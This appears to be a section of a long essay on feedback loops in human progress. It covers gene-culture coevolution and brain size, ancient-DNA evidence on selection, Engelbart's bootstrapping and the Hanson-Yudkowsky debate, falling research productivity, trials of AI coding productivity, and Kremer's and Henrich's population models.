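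Other theories predict some of the same patterns. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares the cultural explanation with the view that brains grew because individuals competed to outwit one another, a process that could also have reinforced itself. In a separate simulation, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) found that culture could drive runaway brain growth, especially when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group. Both simulations make the cultural loop plausible, but neither can show that it caused human brains to grow.

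### Why brains stopped growing

If the loop did operate, something must have weakened it, since human skulls stopped expanding at least 200,000 years ago. In the simulation, doubling the size of a brain full of knowledge quadruples the risk of death. Knowledge can't offset this risk indefinitely, because a brain can't hold more knowledge than its size allows.

In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues estimated that the human brain uses the most energy at around age five, when it consumes about two-thirds as much as the whole body uses at rest. Children's bodies grow unusually slowly at about the same age, presumably because the brain uses so much of the available energy.

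Birth may impose another limit. Babies with large heads are more likely to need an unplanned caesarean or delivery with instruments. The traditional explanation is that a wider pelvis would make walking harder, so babies have to be born while their heads are still small. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued in 2012 that pregnancy instead ends when the mother can no longer meet the growing baby's energy needs. On either account, much of the brain's growth has to happen after birth, when the child depends on others for food.

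People also need time to fill a large brain with knowledge. A longer childhood gives them that time but delays reproduction and increases the chance of dying before having children. It also makes each generation longer, which slows further genetic change.

Culture could keep growing after brains stopped growing because people didn't all have to know the same things. Muthukrishna and his colleagues suggest that people divided knowledge among themselves and passed it on more accurately, for example through schooling. Their simulation leaves out writing, so no individual in it can use knowledge that doesn't fit in their own brain, a limit that real people escaped without their brains growing further.

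Some researchers think human brains have shrunk in the last 10,000 to 20,000 years. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues analysed 985 skulls and dated a decline in brain size to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people needed less brain tissue once they could rely on knowledge held by the group. Brains also shrink for a time in the simulations, when social learners start to benefit from discoveries they couldn't have made themselves.

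Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-analysed the data the next year and found no such decline. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the last century, leaving too few to date a change 3,000 years ago. DeSilva's team replied that brains had shrunk and that only the timing and the cause were in doubt. Because bodies also became smaller after the last ice age, even a real decline might be weak evidence about people's abilities.

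### A speed limit

Breeders of plants and animals use a simple equation to predict how quickly selection will change a trait:

R = h²S.

S is the difference between a trait's average among the individuals who become parents and its average across their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

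Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.5, and parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. The trait then rises by 0.05 standard deviations per generation, so a full standard deviation takes 20 generations, or about 560 years if each lasts 28 years. These numbers are not estimates for any real human trait, and the calculation favors fast change because it assumes that selection keeps the same strength and direction throughout. IQ scores rose by almost two standard deviations in about a century, which is far too fast for selection of this strength.

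Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, divide the equation by the length of a generation, G, to compare genes with culture:

change per unit of time = h²S/G.

For culture, G is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which can range from seconds to decades. If a cultural trait had the same h² and S as in the illustration but people typically passed it on after a year, it would change by one standard deviation in 20 years. Skills such as reading or navigation may take many years to learn well enough to teach, which reduces culture's speed advantage. Nobody has good general estimates of h² and S for culture, so the equation mainly shows why shorter generations matter.

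This limit also applies to the loop between brains and culture. Each improvement in the brain requires people with different genes to have different numbers of surviving children, so the loop would have been slow even with a high feedback gain.

### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can now measure how quickly genes changed by comparing DNA from people who lived at different times. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people, to find variants whose frequency had changed consistently in one direction.

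Migration can produce similar changes. If a variant is common among newcomers who replace part of a population, it becomes more frequent even if it doesn't help anyone survive. Akbari and colleagues therefore used the genetic similarity between every pair of individuals to predict each variant's frequency, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. An overwhelming trend in the genes associated with height disappeared once they made this correction.

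They found 479 places in the genome with more than a 99 per cent probability of selection, though they estimate that such selection caused only about 2 per cent of all changes in gene frequencies. Variants affecting immunity and inflammation were especially common among the 479. Selection on immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson found 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from five regions of the world. The smaller number partly reflects different data and methods, so we can't conclude that selection was rarer outside Europe.

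Even strong selection on a single variant is slow. In the model used by Akbari and his colleagues, if p is a variant's frequency and s is the strength of selection on it, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by s every two generations, or 58 years. The median strength at the places they identified was 0.86 per cent. For a variant to go from 10 to 50 per cent, the logarithm has to rise by about 2.2, which takes

(2.2/0.0086) × 58 ≈ 15,000 years.

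Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. To calculate a polygenic score, researchers add up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, for years of schooling by 0.63, and for household income by 1.12. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no detectable trend.

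The increase of 0.74 standard deviations is in a polygenic score, which captures only part of the genetic influence on intelligence, so it doesn't correspond to an equal increase in intelligence itself. The score's weights come from industrialised societies, and a variant may have had different effects among Bronze Age farmers. Selection can't have favoured long schooling or high household income in societies that had neither schools nor wages. Many of the variants that raise these scores are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured something to do with metabolism.

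The scores can also reflect how parents raise their children. Parents with certain variants may bring up their children differently, so a variant can appear to affect a child's schooling directly when it affected the home. Comparisons within families can separate these effects. Akbari and his colleagues still found an upward trend in the schooling score when they used such comparisons, but the evidence was much weaker because fewer people have taken part in these studies. The trend also appeared when they used weights from East Asian populations, so migration within Europe is unlikely to explain it.

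Selection therefore probably acted on variants that influence the brain, but we don't know which ability it favoured, if any. The trend in the intelligence score was also more than 20 times slower than in the breeder's-equation illustration. The trend hasn't continued in one direction either, since the schooling score fell in Iceland over the last century.

### Whether culture is overtaking genes

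Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations. Part of their case is cultural pre-emption, in which people solve a problem before natural selection can. For example, caesareans save mothers and babies who would otherwise die, which weakens selection against difficult births. They expect a growing share of useful information to be stored in culture rather than in genes.

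They also think the unit of adaptation is changing. A hospital depends on a whole society's knowledge and organisation, so how long people live depends increasingly on the group they belong to. They compare humans to the single cells that evolved into many-celled organisms. Waring and Wood developed the theory further in *BioScience* in 2025, and the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* quotes Waring saying that human evolution "seems to be changing gears".

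The claim about speed is convincing, but it doesn't follow that genes are ceasing to matter. Dairying and dense settlement created new selection pressures, and the ancient DNA suggests that selection on immunity became stronger as societies grew more complex. Modern medicine may have reversed that trend, but we can't test that with DNA from people who died thousands of years ago.

Waring and Wood's proposed measure of the transition has a problem too. In their preprint, they take the differences between people that culture explains, C, and those that genes explain, G, and calculate

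T = C/(C + G).

If C and G are equal, T is 0.5. Suppose a country then gives everyone the same good schooling and medicine, and C falls to a third of its former value. T drops to 0.25, although everyone depends on culture at least as much as before. T therefore depends on how unequally people share in a culture, as well as how much they rely on it. Comparing many societies would reduce this problem but not remove it, because useful practices also spread between societies.

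Waring and Wood's best evidence that genes once limited culture is that stone tools changed very little for nearly two million years. Archaeologists suspect that the makers' inherited abilities limited what they could learn and pass on. Toolmaking later became more complex, probably after genetic changes that had spread partly because of the benefits of better tools. If so, culture helped to change Yudkowsky's protected level. But nobody could choose the next improvement to the brain or test it before passing it on, and most of the growth in human knowledge came after brains had stopped getting bigger.

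## Computers as aids to thought, and falling research productivity

People can redesign a computer program in an afternoon and test it before anyone relies on it. Programmers also use programs to write other programs, so better software can help people make still better software. In the early 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart planned a research project around this loop, which few people have pursued so deliberately.

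### People and tools as one system

In 1945 Engelbart, then a naval radar operator in the Philippines, read an article by the scientist Vannevar Bush about an imaginary desk at which people could browse and link documents on microfilm. According to the Computer History Museum, it occurred to him some years later that a computer with a radar-style screen could serve the same purpose.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) lists four things that extend people's inborn abilities. Artefacts are physical objects, such as pencils and computers. Language includes words, symbols and the concepts people use to divide up the world. Methodology covers procedures and strategies for solving problems, and training gives people the skill to use the other three. Engelbart treated the person and these four things as one system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology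 in which he is trained. He wanted to know which parts of the system people could redesign, whereas Clark and Chalmers asked whether the tools belong to the mind.

Engelbart thought people perform complicated tasks by combining simpler ones. To write a memo, someone plans it, works out the content, composes the text, makes copies and sends them out, and each of these steps contains smaller ones. Changing a small step can therefore change the larger ones. Engelbart imagined an electric typewriter that printed a hidden code with every letter, and a pen-like reader that could copy any previously typed line into a new draft. This would reduce typing and let a writer rearrange a draft in minutes. The writer could then put down thoughts in any order and keep track of a more complicated argument, and might then invent ways of working that weren't practical before.

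The writer Michael Nielsen (2015) gives the modern example of Scrivener, a program for authors that keeps research notes and draft text in separate places. Authors could always do this by hand. Nielsen thinks the built-in division greatly improves their results, though he offers no measurements. He also notes that Engelbart's framework leaves out motivation, even though a committed person with bad tools often achieves more than an uncommitted person with excellent ones.

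### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first, because they already worked with computers and it is easy to tell whether a program runs. His research also depended on programming, so any success would speed up the research. He proposed letting four to six people build whatever made them better at their own jobs, then use each new tool to build the next. If they saw no obvious gains after a year or so, they should switch to more careful scientific methods. He came to call this bootstrapping.

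A character in Engelbart's fictional demonstration estimates that three people using the finished system are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. Nobody had built the system yet, so Engelbart was hoping for this gain and had not measured it.

At the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart set up a laboratory that had about 50 staff at its peak. Their main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS. In December 1968 they demonstrated it to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, most of whom had never seen a mouse, a clickable link, a shared document or a live video call. The staff also used the system for their own work, and over about five years they filed more than 30,000 entries in its permanent journal.

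The laboratory then declined. Its main sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, cut back its grants, and Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto hired many of the best staff. In 1977 the institute sold the project to Tymshare, a company with little interest in Engelbart's larger aims.

Bardini and Friedewald (2002) argue in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* that bootstrapping itself caused some of the trouble. At first, the people who built NLS were also its users. Engelbart then wanted to spread it through his laboratory's information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. But many of the network's users only wanted a library. They found NLS hard to learn, and they could send messages with simpler programs. Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted in 1973 that his colleagues often had to see users' needs "in NLS terms". Staff also complained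 that serving these users left less time for research.

Bardini and Friedewald also describe personal conflicts, including compulsory discussion groups in 1972 and a fashionable self-improvement course that divided the staff. Their evidence about the course is weaker than their evidence about the network because it comes partly from a fictionalised memoir. Still, Watson's memo points to a general weakness of bootstrapping. A team that builds tools for itself quickly learns what helps its own members, but may learn little about what would help others.

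The mouse, a minor accessory to NLS, eventually reached billions of people. The web later spread a much simpler form of Engelbart's linked documents, without most of his features for collaboration. Both were easy to learn, and they spread further than the tools that needed more training. Training was the part of his system that he could not reduce for each new user.

### Why the team did not pull ahead

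Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to conclude from Engelbart's failure. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools secret and uses them to make better ones, until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century years before his rivals, and had a skilled team working on tools for making tools. Yet the team didn't seem to become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do better.

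Yudkowsky first answered that Engelbart's tools had affected only a small part of the mental work. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. The hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and writers still had to do that themselves. Engelbart's software also could not turn its users into people like Engelbart. Yudkowsky cited the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which took 43 people at Microsoft more than a year to agree on and was still unimpressive.

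Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the total gain mattered less than the part that went into making better tools.

His other argument was that the team depended on progress made elsewhere. It needed chips, electricity and scientific discoveries from the rest of the world, and its private tools did nothing to speed those up. Suppose a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and a new tool makes the team 50 per cent more productive. If its total rate of progress was 1, the new rate is

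0.99 + (0.01 × 1.5) = 1.005,

a gain of 0.5 per cent. If a gain in progress makes the team's tools better by the same proportion, the feedback gain, k, is about 0.01. The formula 1/(1 − k) then gives a total of about 1.01, so the loop adds only 1 per cent to the original improvement. Even a tool that made the team ten times as productive would raise its rate of progress by just 9 per cent.

Yudkowsky invented these percentages, but the argument about outside progress doesn't depend on their exact size. His argument about typewriters is weaker, because it assumes that a tool saves time on one step and doesn't change the others. Engelbart expected the saving to change how people did the rest of the work. If he was right, the share of time people spend typing is a poor guide to how much a better typewriter could help them. Nobody measured the laboratory's productivity carefully enough to settle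 this.

### The whole industry as the successful version

One commenter told Yudkowsky that Engelbart's project had succeeded after all, as a worldwide industry rather than a single team. Nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a new chip without using existing chips. The industry also largely avoids the problem of depending on outside progress, because if chip designers, programmers and equipment makers all have better tools, far more than 1 per cent of the progress they rely on speeds up.

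Yudkowsky described this success as a broad, slow cascade that had blended into ordinary economic growth, and he didn't think the loop was strong enough for k to exceed 1. For decades, though, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. To judge how much of this was computers improving themselves, we also need to know how much human effort went into keeping the doubling going.

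### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured that effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the percentage rate of technical progress divided by the research effort spent on it:

research productivity = (annual growth in technology) / (effective number of researchers).

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a field once advanced 4 per cent a year with 100 researchers and now needs 200 to advance at the same rate, its research productivity has halved.

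For the economy as a whole, they measure technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

| | Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | US economy since the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | Steady, about 35% a year | Fell by nearly half |
| Research effort | Rose 18-fold | Rose 23-fold |
| Research productivity | Fell to 1/18 | Fell to 1/41 |
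| Average annual fall | 6.8% | 5.1% |

Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Judging by figures for the whole economy, the United States has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity also fell for individual products, including chips, crops and medical treatments. They studied products separately because research productivity for the whole economy could fall simply from researchers spreading their efforts over more products, even if progress on each one was as easy as ever.

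Other critics object to measuring progress in percentages. In 2014 the chip industry added about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with only 18 times the effort. Measured by transistors added, its researchers had become more than 100,000 times as productive. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2018 that we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce only constant percentage growth, because nearly every field shows this pattern. The pattern may be normal, but runaway acceleration requires the percentage growth rate to rise, so percentages are the right measure of how close the industry came to it.

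Total factor productivity is also a poor measure of ideas, because a recession or a badly run industry can lower it even when inventors do as well as before. Teresa Fort and her colleagues argued in 2025 that ideas have not become harder to find, although growth has. They followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable. Patent counts are also flawed, since firms may patent smaller advances or file patents for legal reasons. Still, the 41-fold fall is much less certain than the figure for chips, because transistors can be counted directly.

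Even the figure for chips may exaggerate the decline, because manufacturers also spent research money on making chips cheaper and more energy-efficient. Research can also become less productive without ideas becoming harder to find, because a growing field may recruit less able people and more of its teams may duplicate one another's work.

### How tools can help while productivity falls

Research productivity can fall even when computers make researchers more effective. Suppose better tools made each researcher h times as effective, while the next improvement became d times as hard. Research productivity then changes by a factor of h/d, which for chips is 1/18. If tools doubled what a researcher could do, the next improvement became 36 times as hard, and if they made researchers ten times as effective, it became 180 times as hard. We can't tell from Bloom's data which is closer to the truth.

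Tools could have helped even as productivity fell, provided that difficulty rose faster than the tools improved. This is plausible because engineers tend to make the easy improvements first, later transistors had to be only a few dozen atoms across, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. If the former Intel employee who answered Yudkowsky was right about how heavily chip design depends on computing power, h was large, and the industry needed both far better tools and 18 times the effort to maintain its pace.

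Bloom and his colleagues also measure research effort in a way that hides part of the help computers give. They count research spending, which includes the cost of computers, so a new tool raises measured productivity only if it achieves more than the extra researchers a firm could have hired for the same money.

The data do allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. Suppose technology A improves at the rate

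dA/dt = cSAᵃ,

where S is research effort and c is a constant. This is the equation for people improving their tools, with research effort in place of the fixed ability of the brain. Dividing by A and S shows that research productivity is cAᵃ⁻¹. For chips, it fell by 6.8 per cent a year while A grew by 35 per cent a year, so a − 1 is about −6.8/35, or −0.2, and *a* is about 0.8. That is less than the 1 needed for constant percentage growth without extra effort.

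We can use this to ask what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Starting from A = 1 and growth of 35 per cent a year, the solution is

A = (1 + 0.07t)⁵.

The fitted curve implies that, without added people and money, the number of transistors would have risen about 800-fold over 40 years. It actually rose about a million-fold. The 800-fold estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the conditions that produced it, but it shows how misleading the steady doubling was. Chips would still have helped make better chips, but the percentage gain would have shrunk each year. The added people and money kept the growth rate constant.

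The same calculation for the whole economy gives a value of about −2, which would mean that each advance makes the next one harder even in absolute terms. The exact value means little, given the doubts about total factor productivity.

### Programmers with AI tools

Engelbart wanted to start with programmers because their productivity is relatively easy to measure and they could use their gains to build better tools. Programmers have been among the first to rely heavily on generative AI, so studies of their work come close to the test he had in mind.

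METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

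The trial gives a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains from AI. It is weaker evidence about today's AI tools, because the developers knew their own code unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and the models they used are long out of date.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR considered this "very weak evidence" about the size of the benefit, because many developers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the returning developers as essentially unchanged from the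 first trial. The reviewers may have misread the minus sign that METR used to show time saved.

Even when programmers write code faster, someone still has to check it. The same review cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time needed to review their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, is named for the same bottleneck and follows a company that set its staff a "2x" target.

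Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the gain from AI reaches finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so some of the extra releases may have been of little use.

This loss between coding and release resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the typewriter. Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

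0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of its former level, so a team can make about 30 per cent more releases. The real shares surely vary, and people may simply be writing more code for each release. But if 36 per cent were right, even instantaneous coding could raise releases by only about 56 per cent. To go beyond that, programmers would need tools that also speed up deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it.

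## Population size, learning costs and the long-run pace of growth

The chip industry kept up its pace of improvement largely by adding researchers. The human population has grown too, from perhaps 4 million at the end of the last ice age to more than 8 billion today. If each person has some chance of inventing something, progress should have sped up even if nobody became better at inventing. We therefore can't credit cognitive tools with an acceleration until we know how much of it came from population growth.

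### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size. Any number of people can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people should produce twice as much progress for everyone. Technology then grows at the percentage rate gp, where p is population and g is how inventive the average person is.

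Kremer also followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises until it reaches the limit of the food supply. Better technology then leads to more people, not richer ones, and population grows in step with technology:

dp/dt = cp²,

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is cp, so it doubles whenever the population doubles. This is runaway acceleration, and it makes population infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar equation to population data and put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026.

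Kremer compared his prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. In the simplest fit, each billion people added about 0.52 percentage points to annual population growth.

| Period | Population at the start | Actual annual growth | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 to 200 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.09% |
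| 1800 to 1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960s | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980s | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule is impressively accurate for one so simple: it was right to within roughly a factor of two while population grew a thousandfold. But it works only on average over long periods. By the same estimates, world population didn't grow between AD 200 and 400, and it fell in the 14th century because of the Black Death.

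The model fits with g held constant, so in it people in 1960 are no better at inventing than people in 10,000 BC, and growth speeds up because there are more of them. This counts against the view that cognitive tools drove the acceleration. Numerals and writing could still have had an effect, though, if they made people more inventive while the remaining inventions became harder.

Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut several populations off from one another, which provided another test. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together had the most land, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas, Australia and Tasmania followed in order of size, and everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions had only a one in 24 chance of falling in this order at random. But four is a very small sample, and the regions also differed in climate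 and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

Countries that are in contact with each other don't follow the pattern. Britain, for example, industrialised before China, which had far more people. Kremer argues that such countries share ideas, so a small one can use what a large one invents. He also accepts that inventiveness per person varies with income and institutions, so schooling and writing could have affected it.

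### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson thought growth had accelerated in a few sudden steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted estimates of total world output with a small number of growth modes. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a faster mode takes over.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest |
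|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each growth mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson relied on this pattern when he argued with Yudkowsky about what had caused past speed-ups. He noted that if the next transition were similar, output would start doubling every week or two.

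The estimated doubling time for industry depends heavily on how the modes combine. Hanson's preferred formula, which allows a long, gradual transition from farming to industry, gives 6.3 years. When he added the modes together instead, he needed an extra one between farming and industry that doubled every 58 years, and industry's doubling time rose to 15 years. Both versions fit the data much more closely than a single accelerating curve did, but they had more adjustable numbers, which would have improved the fit even if the separate modes weren't real.

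The preferred formula implies that output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, down from roughly 15 when Hanson wrote. But output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

Roodman instead fitted a smooth curve, while allowing random shocks such as epidemics to push output away from it. In his preferred version, which uses data from 10,000 BC onwards, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. If the curve is projected forward, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman doesn't believe this will happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could speed up or collapse.

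### How much the ancient data can support

These studies confirm one another less than they seem to, because they share much of their data. Kremer took most of his early figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. The economist Brad De Long based his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's estimates. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for every date before 1500 in his widely used figures.

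Nobody recorded incomes in the ancient world either. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long inferred them from population growth, using a relationship between the two that held at low incomes from roughly 1850 to 1950. De Long's figures for ancient output therefore add little information to the population figures.

The population figures can be very uncertain. McEvedy and Jones put world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. Kremer found that population predicted growth in Deevey's data too, and argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship, not create it. An underestimate for one period makes growth over the next period look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. His argument doesn't apply to errors that all the estimates share.

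Even so, growth must have sped up. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, population grew by an average of 0.037 per cent a year. If it had always grown at that rate, reaching 4 million people in 10,000 BC would have meant starting from a single couple only about 39,000 years earlier, long after our species had spread through Africa. Average growth before farming must therefore have been much slower.

The shape of the acceleration is harder to establish. Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the rapid growth of the last 200 years could come from either continuous acceleration or a new way of growing. A smooth curve would suggest that one feedback loop operated throughout, while steps would suggest that a few rare changes mattered most.

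### Fewer children

In Kremer's model, ideas led to more food, food led to more people, and people led to more ideas. Richer families began to break this loop by having fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. The rule of 0.52 percentage points per billion people would have predicted growth of 4 per cent a year for the 2019 population of 7.7 billion. The population actually grew by about 1 per cent, and even the United Nations' high projection has growth falling to 0.7 per cent by 2100.

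Kremer explains the change by dropping his assumption that population adjusts instantly to technology. People can have only so many children, so once technology improved fast enough, population could not keep up and incomes began to rise. As people became richer, they had more surviving children at first, but fewer once incomes were high. Economists and demographers have proposed several reasons for the decline, including lower child mortality, better contraception, and more opportunities for women outside the home. Schooling probably contributed too, since it makes children more expensive to raise and gives women other options. If so, schooling, a cognitive tool that helps people invent things, has also reduced the number of future inventors.

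We can see the effect on growth using the earlier equation dA/dt = cSAᵃ, where A is technology, S is research effort and *a* reflects how much existing technology helps people improve it. The percentage growth rate is cS/A¹⁻ᵃ. When *a* is below 1, this rate stays constant only if S grows as fast as A¹⁻ᵃ. If research effort grows by n per cent a year, technology therefore eventually grows by

n/(1 − a) per cent a year.

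With *a* at −2, the rough estimate for the whole economy, research effort growing at 1 per cent a year supports technological growth of only a third of a per cent a year. If research effort stops growing, the percentage growth rate of technology eventually falls towards zero for any value of *a* below 1. Countries have postponed this by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise above 100 per cent.

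Growth has been steadier than this suggests. Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s without a comparable fall in the growth of income per head. Roodman considers this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration, because standard models produce it only if they assume that some quantity grows at a fixed rate.

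Growth may also be less steady than it looks. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by similar absolute amounts over time rather than by similar percentages. If so, the percentage growth rate is already falling, though slowly enough to be easy to miss.

### How a population can lose a skill

People also have to keep the knowledge they already have. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) models how a society's size affects this. In the model, N people learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, by trying to copy the most skilled person they know. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

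The most common result is a skill level α below the expert's. The results also vary from one learner to another, and β measures how much. Henrich gives this variation a lopsided shape called a Gumbel distribution, for which the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. The best of N people is in turn β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Combining the two gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

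Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The term −α is the loss from imperfect copying. The rest is the gain from having many different attempts to choose from. β is part of that gain, so a society benefits when its learners make varied mistakes, some of which turn out to be improvements.

To find the population at which skill neither rises nor falls, we set Δz to zero. This gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, and so

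N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A society with fewer than N* learners gradually loses the skill. The ratio α/β is larger for skills that are harder to copy, and each increase of 1 in this ratio multiplies N* by about 2.7.

| Skill | α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy | 7 | About 616 | +2.09β | +0.26β |
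| Harder to copy | 9 | About 4,550 | +0.09β | −1.74β |

If the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 800, people therefore keep improving at the easier skill while they lose the harder one.

In Henrich's model, once a population is well above the threshold, further growth makes little difference. Going from 4 million learners to 8 billion would less than double the rate of improvement for a skill with a ratio of 7, because the rate depends only on the logarithm of population size. In Kremer's model, the same increase would speed up improvement 2,000-fold. The results differ because Kremer counts all the inventions a population makes, whereas Henrich looks at one skill that everyone learns from the same expert.

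Actual progress probably involves both, since people also make new inventions by combining old ones. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which separate groups invent things and then mix their inventions when people migrate. In that model, small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on how much culture accumulates.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed his model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers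 and several kinds of net.

About 4,000 people then lived in Tasmania. Henrich estimated that each skill had about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people, after leaving out children and assuming that only men or only women practised each craft. That is enough to maintain the easier skill in the table but not the harder one. The model also fits the slight improvement in Tasmanians' stone tools and the disappearance of their bone tools, since Henrich considers stone tools easier to copy.

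Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. For example, they may have stopped fishing because seals were a better source of food. In response, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where foragers lived in a similar but colder climate. They fished with nets, lines and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven tools. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

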